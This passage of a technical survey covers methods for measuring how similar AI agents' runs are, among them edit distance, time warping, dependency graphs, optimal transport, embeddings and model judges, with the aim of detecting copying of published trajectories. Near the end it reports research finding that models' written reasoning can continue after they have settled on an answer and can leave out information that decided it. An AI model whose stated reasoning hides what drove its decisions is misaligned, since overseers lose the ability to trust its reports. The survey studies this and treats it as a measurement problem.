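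with W(0, 0) = 0 and every other cell on the two edges set to infinity, so that the first steps must be partners. Moving down or across the table repeats a step at no cost beyond that of the new pair. *AtomEgo* (2026) uses a smoothed version to match the hand movements of people and robots that perform the same action at different speeds.

For tool calls, the method measures whether two agents went through the same stages in the same order, regardless of how many calls each stage took. It suits runs with retries, such as run D, whose four extra calls lowered its edit similarity to 0.56. If all four were failed exchange calls, D's time-warping distance from R would still be 0, because all five of D's exchange calls can pair with R's one. This assumes a distance of 0 between calls to the same tool and 1 between calls to different tools.

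Time warping handles unrelated work badly because it must pair every call with some step in the other trace. None of E's four extra calls matches a step of R, so the distance is 4. Time warping can also violate the triangle inequality. The traces (search, open, open, open) and (search, open) are at distance 0, and the second is at distance 1 from (search, save). The inequality would then limit the distance between the first and third to 1, but it is 3.

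| Trace compared with R | Edit similarity | Global score | Local score | Time-warping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A | 0.83 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 0.60 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| E | 0.56 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| D with four failed exchanges | 0.56 | 6 | 10 | 0 |

The last three traces have the same global score for quite different reasons, and the other two methods separate them.

### When several alignments are equally good

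An investigator may want to know where in a run the resemblance begins, but alignments that place it differently can have the same best score. For example, the edit distance between (search, open) and (search, search, open) is 1 whether the extra search is the first or the second. The resemblance could therefore begin at the first or second step of the longer trace.

*Cross-View Correspondence Is a Measurement Intervention* (2026) shows that such ties can change conclusions about agents. It compared a tie-breaking rule that favours the left with one that favours the right, and the two produced different labels in 55.9% of cases. It also rechecked three claims from an earlier study about whether a mechanism acted early or late in agents' runs. Two were about the coding agent Codex, and both reversed under alignments that were just as good as the original ones. The third, about the open-source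 coding agent OpenHands, held. The OpenHands runs had more varied actions, which fits the explanation that repeated actions cause the ties.

The remedy is to consider all the best alignments together. A move through the table belongs to one of them if its penalty plus the lowest total penalty from the next cell to the end equals the lowest total penalty from the current cell to the end. A second pass through these moves finds the earliest and latest positions that any best alignment allows. A claim that copying began at a particular step is only as precise as that range.

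### From order to dependence

All the methods so far keep the steps of both traces in order, so they penalise harmless reorderings. Suppose an agent makes the same five calls as R but looks up the customer by name and zip code before email. Neither lookup depends on the other's result, and the rest of the run is the same, but the edit distance from R is 2 and the similarity is 0.60, the same as for B.

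For a few known cases, the analyst can mark which steps may change places. AI4Society's *Planning Metrics*, the documentation for a set of tools that compare plans, uses braces to enclose actions that happen at the same time, so R could begin with {email lookup, name-and-zip lookup}. Braces also suit calls that an agent issued together, since their order in the log may come only from the harness.

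A dependency graph generalises the idea. Each call is a node, and an arrow from call u to call v means that v used something u returned. Suppose in run R the customer supplied the order number and the payment method. The order lookup returned the old item's number and its product number. The product lookup used the product number and returned the available variants, and the exchange used item numbers from both lookups. The graph has three arrows, one from the order lookup to the product lookup and one from each of those lookups to the exchange. The two account lookups have no arrows, because no later call used the customer's identifier.

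Any ordering of the calls that respects the arrows has the same graph. The order lookup, product lookup and exchange must stay in sequence, while the account lookups can go anywhere, so there are 5!/3! = 20 possible orderings. The graph is too permissive because it allows the agent to identify the customer after the exchange, while the shop's rules require the agent to do so first. Adding arrows from both account lookups to the order lookup leaves only two orderings, R's own and the one with the account lookups swapped.

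*DynSTEER* (2026), a method for evaluating agents stage by stage, allows for such rules. It has a language model write dependency graphs from the task description and tells the model to draw an arrow only where a need for data, a prerequisite or the goal fixes the order of two steps. The model writes more than one graph for each task, and the graphs should differ if there is a real alternative way to do the task. Two competent analysts could also draw different graphs for the same task.

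### Recovering the arrows from a log

A transcript records the order of calls but rarely the dependencies between them. *GRADE*, which represents agent runs as graphs with one layer for order and another for dependence, labels each dependency as observed, declared or inferred. These labels matter when comparing graphs, since two graphs may differ only because one log contained more information than the other.

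Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, begin with exact evidence. Their prototype, which they presented at a workshop of the database conference VLDB, extracts identifying strings from every tool result, such as file names, web addresses and storage identifiers. It draws an arrow to a later call if the arguments of that call mention one of these strings. In symbols, result e_j feeds call i if

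K(e_j) ∩ refs(args_i) ≠ ∅ and j < i,

where K(e_j) is the set of strings that identify the result and refs(args_i) is the set of things the call's arguments refer to. The condition j < i prevents loops. If an agent goes round the same cycle three times, the graph contains three separate calls.

Other overlaps, such as a shared query term or table column, are only candidates. A language model reviews them and proposes changes to the graph, and the program rejects any change that refers to a missing node or makes an effect precede its cause. The graph keeps exact matches, candidates and the model's changes distinct, so a reader can give the weaker ones less weight.

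String matching produces false arrows when a value appears in two places for unrelated reasons. In run B, the user details might list the order number that the customer has already quoted. A program would draw an arrow from the user details to the order lookup, although the agent already had the number. Yang and colleagues found too many such errors with simple matching, often from dates and common identifiers. They use a language model to check whether the agent took each matched value from the tool's result or already knew it.

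Matching also misses dependencies that leave no shared string. An agent may read two prices and pass on only the difference. It may look up a customer by name because a lookup by email found nobody, so the first result caused the second call without supplying any of its arguments. The problem is harder for coding agents because much of their work passes through files. An agent can edit a program and then run the tests without copying anything from the edit's result into the test command, even though the tests depend on the edit.

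There is little evidence yet on how often these failures occur. Wu and colleagues marked 234 dependencies by hand in 10 traces as a first test set. They call their early results promising but give no accuracy figures.

A different approach infers the arrows from many runs of the same task. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, treat each trace as a noisy ordering of one hidden graph. An arrow from step u to step v is more plausible if u always comes first, and an arrow between them is unlikely if the order varies across runs. Calculating the exact probability would require counting every ordering a graph allows, which quickly becomes infeasible, so their method, BPOP, uses an approximation. They tested it on cloud service setup tasks, where some steps can run at the same time.

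BPOP does not need shared strings, so it could find a dependency between an edit and a test. But it has a serious weakness for investigating copying. If all the runs come from one model that always tries the email lookup first, this habit looks the same in the data as a requirement of the task, and the inferred graph may show a free choice as a required step. Using runs from several unrelated models would reduce the risk.

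### Graph edit distance

Graph edit distance is the smallest total cost of the changes that turn one graph into another. A change can insert, delete or relabel a node, or insert or delete an arrow, and each might cost 1. The distance is hard to compute because it depends on which node of one graph is matched to which node of the other. Nodes can mostly be matched by name in small graphs where every tool appears once. But when large graphs contain many calls to the same tool, the number of possible pairings becomes very large, and no known method finds the exact distance quickly in every case.

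Yang and colleagues use graph edit distance as a baseline in their study of distillation and convert it to a similarity with the formula

1 − d / (|V₁| + |V₂| + |E₁| + |E₂|),

where d is the distance and the denominator counts the nodes and arrows of both graphs. The denominator is what it would cost, at 1 per change, to delete the whole of one graph and build the other from nothing.

The next table applies this to R, with arrows only for data flow. In run A, the calculation uses prices from the order and product lookups, so it adds one node and two arrows. In run B, the user details step takes the customer's identifier and supplies the payment method for the exchange. B has no email lookup, so the smallest edit relabels the email lookup node as user details and adds two arrows.

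| Graph compared with R's | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| account lookups swapped | 0 | 1 − 0/16 = 1.00 |
| run A | 3 | 1 − 3/19 = 0.84 |
| run B | 3 | 1 − 3/18 = 0.83 |
| same calls, but the customer supplied the new item's number | 1 | 1 − 1/15 = 0.93 |
| same shape, five different tools | 5 | 1 − 5/16 = 0.69 |

The swap no longer adds to the distance, as intended. Comparing graphs also reveals a difference that edit distance over tool names misses. If the customer already knew the new item's number, the agent could make R's five calls in R's order without using the product lookup's result in the exchange. The two action traces would then have identical tool names, but the agent's graph would lack the arrow from the lookup to the exchange.

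The last row shows a weakness of the formula: two runs with no tool in common still score 0.69 if their graphs have the same shape, because relabelling a node adds less to the edit distance than deleting it and inserting another. Scores therefore cluster in the upper part of the scale. All 18 models that Yang and colleagues compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 59% and 83%, although the demands of the shared tasks must account for part of that. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), which compares plans for groups of agents with correct plans, uses graph edit distance for the structure of the plan and a separate score for the descriptions of its steps, so readers can see whether two plans agree in structure or in content.

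The result also depends on which arrows the graph includes. Yang and colleagues also draw an arrow between consecutive calls unless a dependency already connects them. With these arrows, swapping the account lookups again gives a distance of 2, and the similarity falls from 1.00 to 0.90. An analyst who wants to ignore order has to leave them out.

### Optimal transport

Graph edit distance pairs whole nodes, so one long search in the first run cannot correspond to three short searches in the second. Optimal transport allows this. Give each trace a total weight of 1 and spread it evenly over the steps. A transport plan T states how much weight moves from each step of the first trace to each step of the second. As *Diffusion enabled Optimal Transport distances for graph matching* (2026) sets out, the distance is the smallest possible value of

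Σ c(a_i, b_j) T_ij,

where every step must send out and receive exactly its own weight. Because a step's weight can split, the best plan is the solution of a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve efficiently.

In this form, transport ignores order. With a cost of 0 for the same tool and 1 for different tools, the distance between R and R in reverse is 0. The distance between R and A is 1/6, the weight that A gives to its calculation. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem in training agents to imitate an expert: the plan can match moments far apart in time, or even parts of the two trajectories that run in opposite directions. One remedy in the survey is to restrict the timing of matches. Another, AILOT, compares pairs of states a fixed interval apart, so that two moments match only if the agents were also moving in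 the same direction. The equivalent for tool calls would be to compare each call together with a later one.

The Gromov–Wasserstein distance brings in structure more directly. It compares the relations within one trace with the relations within the other. Let C(i, k) be 1 if step k of the first trace used the result of step i, and 0 otherwise, and let C′ be the same for the second trace. The distance comes from the plan that minimises

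Σ |C(i, k) − C′(j, l)|² T_ij T_kl,

where the sum runs over all pairs of steps in both traces. Steps match well if they play similar roles. *PrefO2O* (2026) uses such matches to carry preference labels from one set of trajectories to another. On its own, though, this distance takes no account of which tools the agents called. A "fused" version takes a weighted average of the two sums, so that a match needs both a similar tool and a similar role.

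For example, when the customer supplies the new item's number, pairing each call with the call of the same name gives a tool cost of 0. Only the relation between the product lookup and the exchange differs, and its weight is 1/5 × 1/5, so the structure cost is 0.04. Comparing relations makes the calculation harder, because T now appears twice in each term and the problem is no longer linear. This approach is closely related to graph edit distance. *Graph Similarity Meets Optimal Transport* (2026) replaces the one-to-one pairing of nodes in an edit-type distance with fractional weights and gets a quadratic problem of the same kind.

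*OTAP* (Barazandeh, Majumdar and Michailidis, 2026) evaluates agents by applying structure-aware optimal transport to both planning and execution in their trajectories. Comparing planning and execution separately would be useful for detecting copying, because an agent could take its plan from a published path but carry it out with different calls.

### Joining the graphs of several runs

A single number doesn't show which parts of two runs correspond. Wu and colleagues therefore merge the graphs of several runs into one. They describe each call by its tool, the structure of its inputs and outputs, its neighbours in the graph and the original sources of its data. For two calls κ and κ′, the similarity is

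S(κ, κ′) = Σ w_m s_m(κ, κ′),

where each s_m compares one of these features on a scale from 0 to 1 and the weights w_m add up to 1. The program groups similar calls from different runs and turns each group into one node. It then merges arrows that connect the same groups and records which runs contributed to each. Two calls to the same tool can land in different groups if they serve different purposes.

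Wu and colleagues tried this on three runs of Discovera, an agent that analyses genetic data. The best-scoring run loaded two cancer datasets, filtered and joined them, removed genes that were not specific to the question, and tested which biological processes the remaining genes belonged to. These steps formed a direct path in the merged graph, and the two lower-scoring runs departed from it with extra calls and side branches.

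An investigator could instead use the same graph to look for unusual overlap between runs. Parts that every run shares probably come from the task. A branch that appears in the published path and one later run, but in none of a large number of independent runs, deserves a closer look. Wu and colleagues did not test this use, and three runs would be far too few for it. They also say they have not tried very long traces or large collections, and that their weights still need principled tuning. Changing the weights could split or merge the branches an investigator cares about.

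### The cost of tolerance

If a metric treats a reordering as harmless, it can no longer use that reordering as evidence. For example, R's data graph allows 20 orderings. Suppose that independent agents used all 20 equally often, and that an agent following R always kept R's order. R's order would then be 20 times as likely to appear in a later run if the agent had followed R than if it had worked independently. Comparing only the graphs would discard this evidence, because every ordering would get the same score.

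Real agents strongly prefer some orders over others, so the loss from ignoring order may be much smaller or larger. If 90% of independent runs used R's order anyway, a match would multiply the odds of copying by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and ignoring order would discard almost no evidence. If only 2% did, the factor would be 50. A match in order is the strongest evidence of copying when the order is unusual, for example when a published path checks something long before the result is useful and a later run does the same.

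The other methods discard different evidence. Time warping treats one search and five identical searches as the same stage, so it cannot detect that two agents both needlessly repeated a search five times. Local alignment ignores everything outside the matching stretch, including a shared detour separated from it by a long run of other calls.

An analyst can tolerate reordering and still measure it by using two separate scores. The first compares the runs' dependency graphs. The second considers only the pairs of calls whose order the graph doesn't fix, and is the percentage of those pairs that both runs put in the same order. R's five calls form ten pairs, and the data arrows fix the order of three. The run with the swapped account lookups agrees with R on six of the other seven, or 86%. If the graph also includes arrows for the shop's identification rule, the account lookups are the only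 pair whose order isn't fixed, and the agreement is 0%. Because the second score depends on which arrows the graph includes, an analyst should choose them before looking at the suspect run.

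## Comparing reasoning transcripts by embeddings and model judges

An agent can borrow an argument from a published path without repeating any of the tool calls in that path, and the borrowing then shows only in the transcript's prose. Prose is harder to compare than tool calls because two agents rarely write the same sentence, even when they mean the same thing. Researchers therefore either turn the texts into vectors and measure how close they are, or ask a language model to read both texts and score their similarity.

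### From text to a score

Most embedding methods first split the text into steps. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) compared how models explain the same answer in seven languages. Their program looks for headings such as "Step 1:", then for numbered lists, then for paragraph breaks. They had asked the models to use such headings, and the program found steps in at least 99.8% of the explanations. Agents seldom number their thoughts, so an analyst has to choose other boundaries, such as one step per message, and the choice affects the similarity score.

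An embedding model then turns each step into a vector. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

In this invented example, two agents each explain an exchange in three steps. The rows are the first agent's steps, the columns are the second's, and each cell shows the cosine similarity between the two steps.

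| | Q1: check that the order has arrived | Q2: find the account by email | Q3: pick the same shoe in a larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P1: look up the account by email** | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| **P2: make sure the order has arrived** | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| **P3: pick the same shoe in a cheaper colour** | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

The average of all nine cells is 0.60. This is a poor score because it includes pairs that nobody would expect to match, and even a text compared with itself would get less than 1. A better method takes each step's highest cosine with any step of the other text. Let p be the average of these maxima over the first text's steps and r the average over the second's. Sun and colleagues combine the two as

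S = 2pr / (p + r).

Here p and r are both 0.90, so S is 0.90. The agents did their first two steps in opposite orders, but this does not affect S. Pairing the steps one to one in order gives an average of (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.62.

Sun and colleagues score order separately, using a version of Kendall's tau. For every pair of steps in one text, it checks whether their best matches come in the same order in the other text. The score is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share that are reversed. In the example, two of the three pairs keep their order and one is reversed, so the score is 1/3. Their version also lets a step partly match several others.

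Aligning the steps also takes their order into account. Tan and colleagues apply the Smith–Waterman algorithm to embedded steps, so the score for pairing two steps depends on how similar their vectors are rather than on whether two codes are equal. They report the average score of the aligned pairs and the share of the expert's steps that were paired. Some of their competition problems have several expert solutions, since a model may solve a problem correctly in a way that one expert did not.

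Local alignment requires random pairs to lower the score on average, but raw cosines rarely do. All nine cosines in the example are positive, even those between steps that share only the shop. Subtracting a threshold, such as 0.6, makes the six poor matches negative and leaves the three good ones positive.

Sun and colleagues deal with the missing zero point by rescaling each cosine c to

(c − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

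and cutting off anything below 0 or above 1. The floor is the average cosine between sentences from answers to different questions. The ceiling is close to the highest cosine between a sentence and its own translation. With a floor of 0.40 and a ceiling of 0.95, the 0.85 between P3 and Q3 becomes 0.82. It stays high because the floor comes from sentences about other subjects, and two sentences about the same shoe will be well above it whatever they recommend.

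### The same topic or the same path

P3 and Q3 reach different decisions about the same shoe. Developers usually train embedding models for search and for sorting documents, where texts on the same subject should lie close together, so the subject can affect an embedding more than the conclusion does. Agents on the same task write about the same customer, order and product, so their texts can have high cosine similarity even before the agents make any choices of their own.

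Embedding models often fail to distinguish texts that differ only in a number. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each paired with two answers that differed only in a number, such as "Alice owns 20%" and "Alice owns 5%". A model passed if it placed the question closer to the correct answer. Guessing would succeed half the time, and the models averaged 54%, or 50% with four-digit numbers. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that in 19 of 24 models, the similarity between numbers followed their spelling more closely than their value. Such a model could place a refund of $1,204 nearer to one of $1,240 than to one of $1,199.

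In *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared embeddings directly with edit distance while training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on puzzles whose solution is an arithmetic expression with a given result. In such training, the model attempts each puzzle several times and learns from the contrast between good and bad attempts, so it learns little from near-identical ones. Their method starts a new branch wherever two continuations are both likely, lets it run for 20 to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), and deletes the new branch if it still resembles the one it came from.

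Xing and colleagues tried four similarity measures and tuned the deletion threshold separately for each. The table shows the share of test puzzles the trained model solved.

| Measure used for pruning | One attempt | Best of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| suffix matching | 74.9% | 81.7% |
| edit distance | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| ROUGE-L | 73.9% | 80.5% |
| cosine of embeddings | 72.9% | 79.8% |

Suffix matching looks for the longest ending of one text that occurs anywhere in the other, and ROUGE-L is the longest common subsequence divided by the length. Both work on tokens, as edit distance does here. Embeddings did worst in both columns. Xing and colleagues think this is probably because embedding models usually learn to tell topics apart, so they miss fine logical distinctions. This explanation fits the task, since all the branches of one puzzle share a topic and differ mainly in their numbers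 and operations.

The experiment only modestly supports the explanation. The embedding version scored 1.8 points below edit distance on single attempts, but it still beat ordinary sampling without branches, which reached 70.7%. The experiment covered one small model, one kind of puzzle and one embedding model, and success after training only indirectly tests whether a measure detected redundant branches.

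BERTScore, a widely used measure of text similarity, applies the best-match method to tokens. It embeds each token in its context, finds the most similar token in the other text and averages the results. Yang and colleagues used it to compare 18 models with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and every score fell between 0.889 and 0.951. GPT-5 scored lowest, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking turned off scored highest. Among other developers' models, Kimi-K2 with thinking came first at 0.938 and GPT-4.1 second at 0.936. A gap that small barely distinguishes them, but the order may still mean something, because Kimi-K2 also came first among those models on the share of two-word sequences in common, with a wider gap of 0.343 to 0.306.

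Embedding a whole text as a single vector loses even more information. Sun and colleagues compared this whole-text cosine similarity with their step-by-step score S for pairs of explanations that reached the same correct answer. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 52% to 67% of the pairs in the top quarter for whole-text similarity were outside the top quarter for S. If the two measures were unrelated, the figure would be 75%. The figure was still 41% to 60% when both explanations were in English and answered paraphrases of one question, so translation is not the main cause.

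Human ratings agreed more closely with the step-by-step score, S, than with the whole-text cosine. Bilingual annotators rated whether the reasoning was equivalent in 120 pairs of explanations by Claude Opus 4.6, half English-Chinese and half English-Spanish. Their ratings had a rank correlation with S of 0.37 for the English-Chinese pairs and 0.44 for the English-Spanish pairs, compared with −0.07 and 0.03 for the whole-text cosine. The ratings also correlated with the order score, so a method that ignores order misses something readers notice. The samples are small and come from one model, and Sun and colleagues present the results only as corroboration.

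Repeating the analysis with other embedding models hardly changed the mismatch in rankings, but it moved the scores up or down. A cut-off such as 0.8 therefore can't be carried over from one embedding model to another, and an investigator should compare a suspect score only with scores from the same model.

### Checks on results, functions and premises

One remedy is to compare the steps' numerical results as well as their embeddings. Xie, Orel and colleagues (2025) built *FINCHAIN*, a benchmark of financial problems, from small programs that calculate every intermediate result. They score each pair of steps, one from the model's solution and one from the program's, by multiplying the cosine of their embeddings by a match term, which is 1 if the results differ by no more than 5% and 0 otherwise. Suppose two steps both subtract the principal from the future value to find the interest. If one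 gets $412 and the other $590, the score is 0 however similar the wording is. If the other gets $425, about 3% more, the score equals the cosine.

Dynamic time warping then aligns the two solutions, and the score is

1 − (cost of the best path) / (length of the path).

The final measure, ChainEval, gives this score a weight of 0.9 and the correctness of the final answer a weight of 0.1.

To test it, financial experts rated the reasoning in 100 solutions that five models wrote for 20 problems. The time-warping score had a rank correlation of 0.640 with their ratings, or 0.655 when the final answer was included. ROUGE-L reached 0.434, and BERTScore had the lowest correlation, 0.287. In the main benchmark, the model MetaMath scored 7.9 out of 100 on ChainEval and Qwen-2.5 scored 60.4, but MetaMath's BERTScore was slightly higher, at 84.9 against 84.2.

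Time warping itself probably explains little of the improvement, since a step-by-step score without it reached 0.604. Xie and colleagues also chose the weight of the final answer to maximise agreement with human ratings, which may inflate the result. The time-warping score did worse on Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves and not just their ranks. It reached 0.492, or 0.584 with the final answer added.

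The experts were rating quality, and good solutions can take different paths. The test on results would even miss some copying. If an agent followed a published solution but made an arithmetic error in the first step, the error could carry into every later result and reduce the score to almost zero, even though the argument was the same. Xie and colleagues also tried a softer version that weights the cosine at 85% and the result at 15%. This version would still detect the copying, but it agreed less well with the experts, at 0.592.

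Another remedy is to remove the subject matter. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) used GPT-4o to label each step of a solution by its function in the reasoning, then compared two solutions' lists of labels by local alignment. It divided the alignment score by the highest score possible for the shorter list, which gave a number from 0 to 1. Under this method, P3 and Q3 match because both choose a product, but a step that chose a flight would match them too. Because the labels are coarse, accidental matches are common. Dividing by the shorter list's highest possible score also means that a three-step text scores 1 if its labels occur consecutively and in the same order anywhere in a fifty-step text.

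*Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026) instead compares only the logic. It defines the similarity of two arguments by the fraction of premises they share, counting logically equivalent premises as the same, and by the overlap in what follows from their conclusions. This would separate P3 from Q3, since a low price and a large size are different reasons. But somebody would first have to turn the agents' prose into explicit premises and conclusions, which is hard to do with working notes full of guesses and abandoned ideas.

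### Asking a model to judge

A language model can detect patterns in two transcripts that no formula measures, such as a shared habit of apologising before giving bad news. But runs may last dozens of turns, and two agents seldom reach the same point on the same turn. Yang and colleagues designed Response Pattern Similarity to deal with this.

A model first labels every message with one of five stages:

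- authentication, in which the agent identifies the customer;
- elicitation, in which it asks for missing details;
- execution, in which it uses tools to look something up or change it;
- verification, in which it asks the customer to confirm a change;
- notification, in which it reports the result.

The program groups each run's messages by stage, with the tool calls alongside, and drops any stage that occurs in only one run. For each shared stage, a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads both sets of messages and scores their similarity in style, structure and alignment from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (very similar). Style covers wording and tone, while structure covers layout, level of detail and the use of templates. Alignment here means whether the two agents' stated intentions relate to their tool calls in the same way, not whether the steps of the two runs can be paired. Two agents that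 both announce lookups and never make them would therefore score high on alignment.

The judge also gives a separate overall score, and Response Pattern Similarity is the average of that score across the shared stages. The overall score need not be the mean of the other three scores. For one Qwen model, it averaged 2.40, below the averages for style (2.62), structure (2.43) and alignment (2.77).

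For similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 3.85, Kimi-K2 with thinking scored 3.65 and GPT-5 scored 2.70. Kimi-K2 and Claude both often began with "Excellent!" or "Perfect!", while GPT-5 was brief and procedural. In one telecom task, GPT-5 told the customer to run tools that only the agent could use, and it scored 1.50. Kimi-K2 and Claude used different words but took the same approach, explaining what to do on the phone itself, and their similarity score was about 3.75.

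The judge's instructions influence these numbers. They sensibly exclude some forced similarity by having the judge disregard wording that the agent's own instructions required. But they also give the purpose as finding signs of distillation, describe a shared anomaly as the strongest sign, and allow high similarity on any one dimension to justify a high overall score. This may bias the judge towards finding resemblance. For an investigation of copying, it would be safer not to tell the judge which run is under suspicion, and to mix in pairs of runs known to be independent.

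Pairing by stage makes the judge's scores more consistent. Yang and colleagues had the judge score three models on 15 tasks, three times each. The standard deviation of repeated scores for the same case was 0.23 to 0.26 with stage pairing and 0.45 to 0.56 without, a reduction of 44% to 55%. They then compared the judge with a second judge, DeepSeek-V3, on 50 stages from runs by Claude and Kimi-K2, and with itself on 100 stages.

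| Comparison | Same score | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| two different judges | 46% | 94% |
| one judge twice, temperature 0 | 79.3% | 94.6% |
| one judge twice, temperature 0.7 (the default) | 53.8% | 93.5% |
| one judge twice, temperature 1 | 39.8% | 88.2% |

At the default setting, the judge matched its own earlier score only slightly more often than a different judge did, so much of the disagreement between the two judges may be random variation rather than a difference in standards, although the samples came from different domains. The figures for agreement within one point are less impressive than they look, because on a five-point scale a judge that always answered 3 would be within a point of every score from 2 to 4.

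Weighted kappa corrects for this kind of chance agreement. It is

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O_ij / Σ (i − j)² E_ij,

where O_ij is the share of cases that received i from one judge and j from the other, and E_ij is the share to expect if the two scored independently with the same overall frequencies. Squaring means that a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. A kappa of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two judges reached 0.70, which is respectable for a judgment as loose as whether two texts are alike.

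The judge is reliable enough to compare models over many tasks, but not to give a verdict on one pair of runs. With a standard deviation of 0.25 per score, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.35 from the judge's randomness alone. If a suspect run scored 3.6 and an independent run scored 3.2, the gap could easily be noise. Averaging over 100 tasks reduces the standard deviation to about 0.035. Scoring one pair repeatedly also reduces the noise, but it can't remove a consistent bias in the judge.

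Scores also depend on the temperature setting. On one set of stages, Kimi-K2's average was 3.71 at temperature 0 and 3.43 at temperature 0.7. The ranking of the three models in this test stayed the same throughout, but that shift is larger than Kimi-K2's 0.16 lead over GPT-4.1 at the default setting. Comparisons are therefore valid only if every score comes from the same judge at the same temperature.

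Agreement between two language models doesn't show that either is right, because they may share the same biases. When Sun and colleagues gave a model judge the same instructions as their human annotators, it followed the humans' ratings less closely than the step-by-step score did. It also never chose the label "substantially different". A judge that rarely calls two texts different will make independent runs look related. Response Pattern Similarity can also rise just because a model has become more fluent. The same problem arises when the score is tested on a model trained on Claude's transcripts.

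### Whether written reasoning reflects what the model did

Embeddings and judges both compare what agents wrote, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, using nine open-weight models and seven benchmarks of mathematics, logic, planning and science. After each written step, they estimated from the model's internal activations how probable the correct answer already was, and counted the model as committed once that probability passed 0.3. They also checked whether the text had stated the answer yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps.

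In 58.0% of about 168,000 mismatches, the internal estimate had settled but the written reasoning continued. Some of this is expected, since a written solution usually states its answer last and a model might use the remaining steps to check its work. Li and colleagues tested whether the extra text contributed to the answer, and much of it apparently did not. Replacing it left the accuracy of the final answer almost unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more. Cutting the reasoning off at one of these steps gave an accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random point.

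Agreement varied widely around the average. It was 91% for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of logic problems but 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task. The method tracks only the correct answer, so it counts a model that had settled on a wrong one as uncommitted. The models were also fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and answered self-contained questions. An agent that has to wait for a tool's result can't settle everything in advance, so its reasoning may be more closely tied to its actions.

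Reading the text was a poor way to detect the problem. Three model judges sorted the mismatches into types from the written reasoning alone, and they agreed well with one another (0.78, corrected for chance). Yet they attributed 82% of the cases they inspected to the model settling early, while the internal measurements mostly pointed to text that continued without effect. The kappa of 0.70 for Response Pattern Similarity likewise shows that two judges respond to the same features of the text, but not whether those features influenced the agents' decisions.

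In an investigation of copying, reasoning that repeats an unusual argument from a published path is evidence that the agent was exposed to the path, even if the agent had already settled on its answer. It is weaker evidence that the agent followed the path, because the argument may not have affected its actions. Different wording is also weak evidence that the agent worked independently. Li and colleagues review earlier studies which found that models can leave out information that decided their answers, so an agent could follow a path closely without mentioning it.

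Tool calls avoid part of this difficulty, because the log records them whatever reasons the agent gave. Similarity in prose also can't stand in for similarity in actions, because the two overlap only partly. Across 16 models, Response Pattern Similarity had a correlation of 0.49 with Yang and colleagues' separate score for tool use.

The full reasoning is often unavailable because some providers return only a summary or nothing at all. Without any reasoning, the comparison has to rely on messages to the user, and the task determines much of their content. For example, any competent shop assistant will repeat the order number and ask for confirmation. If there is a summary, its wording and layout may come from the model that wrote it. Two unrelated agents could then look alike because the same model summarised both, while a phrase that one of them had copied might disappear. The summary may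 also merge or reorder steps, which would distort an alignment. If only one of the two transcripts contains full reasoning, it is fairer to leave that reasoning out and compare the messages and tool calls that both contain.

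## How similar independent runs already are

Reliability studies provide a first estimate of baseline similarity. In these studies, researchers gave the same agent the same task many times to see how consistently it behaved, not to look for copying.

### Ten runs of the same task

Yagubyan ran six models on 19 office tasks, ten times per task, which produced 1,140 traces. The agents had ten simulated tools for contacts, email, calendars, products, weather, arithmetic and notes. A tool always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference between runs had to come from the model. Yagubyan left the temperature at 1.0, the default for most providers. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are.

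Yagubyan averaged the normalised edit similarity of the tool names over all 45 pairs formed by ten runs. The overall mean was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.90).

| Model | Tool-sequence similarity | Argument consistency | Identical final texts | Distinct sequences in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 7.0% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.9% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 4.1% | 1.8 |
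| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 4.7% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 7.5% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 1.4% | 3.3 |

Independent runs score 0.87 against each other on average. If someone publishes a trajectory from one of these models and the same model later scores 0.87 against it on the same task, that is the score we would expect without copying.

Perfect matches between independent runs are common. If ten runs contain two distinct sequences, between 20 (a five-five split) and 36 (a nine-one split) of the 45 pairs are identical. The average of 0.87 therefore combines many perfect matches with a smaller number of pairs that clearly differ.

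Similarity also depended on how precisely the task was worded.

| Kind of task | Tool-sequence similarity | Argument consistency | Distinct sequences in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| scheduling | 0.91 | 0.77 | 1.6 |
| several tools in a chain | 0.90 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| looking up data | 0.89 | 0.65 | 1.9 |
| computation | 0.84 | 0.72 | 2.0 |
| ambiguous requests | 0.79 | 0.52 | 2.4 |

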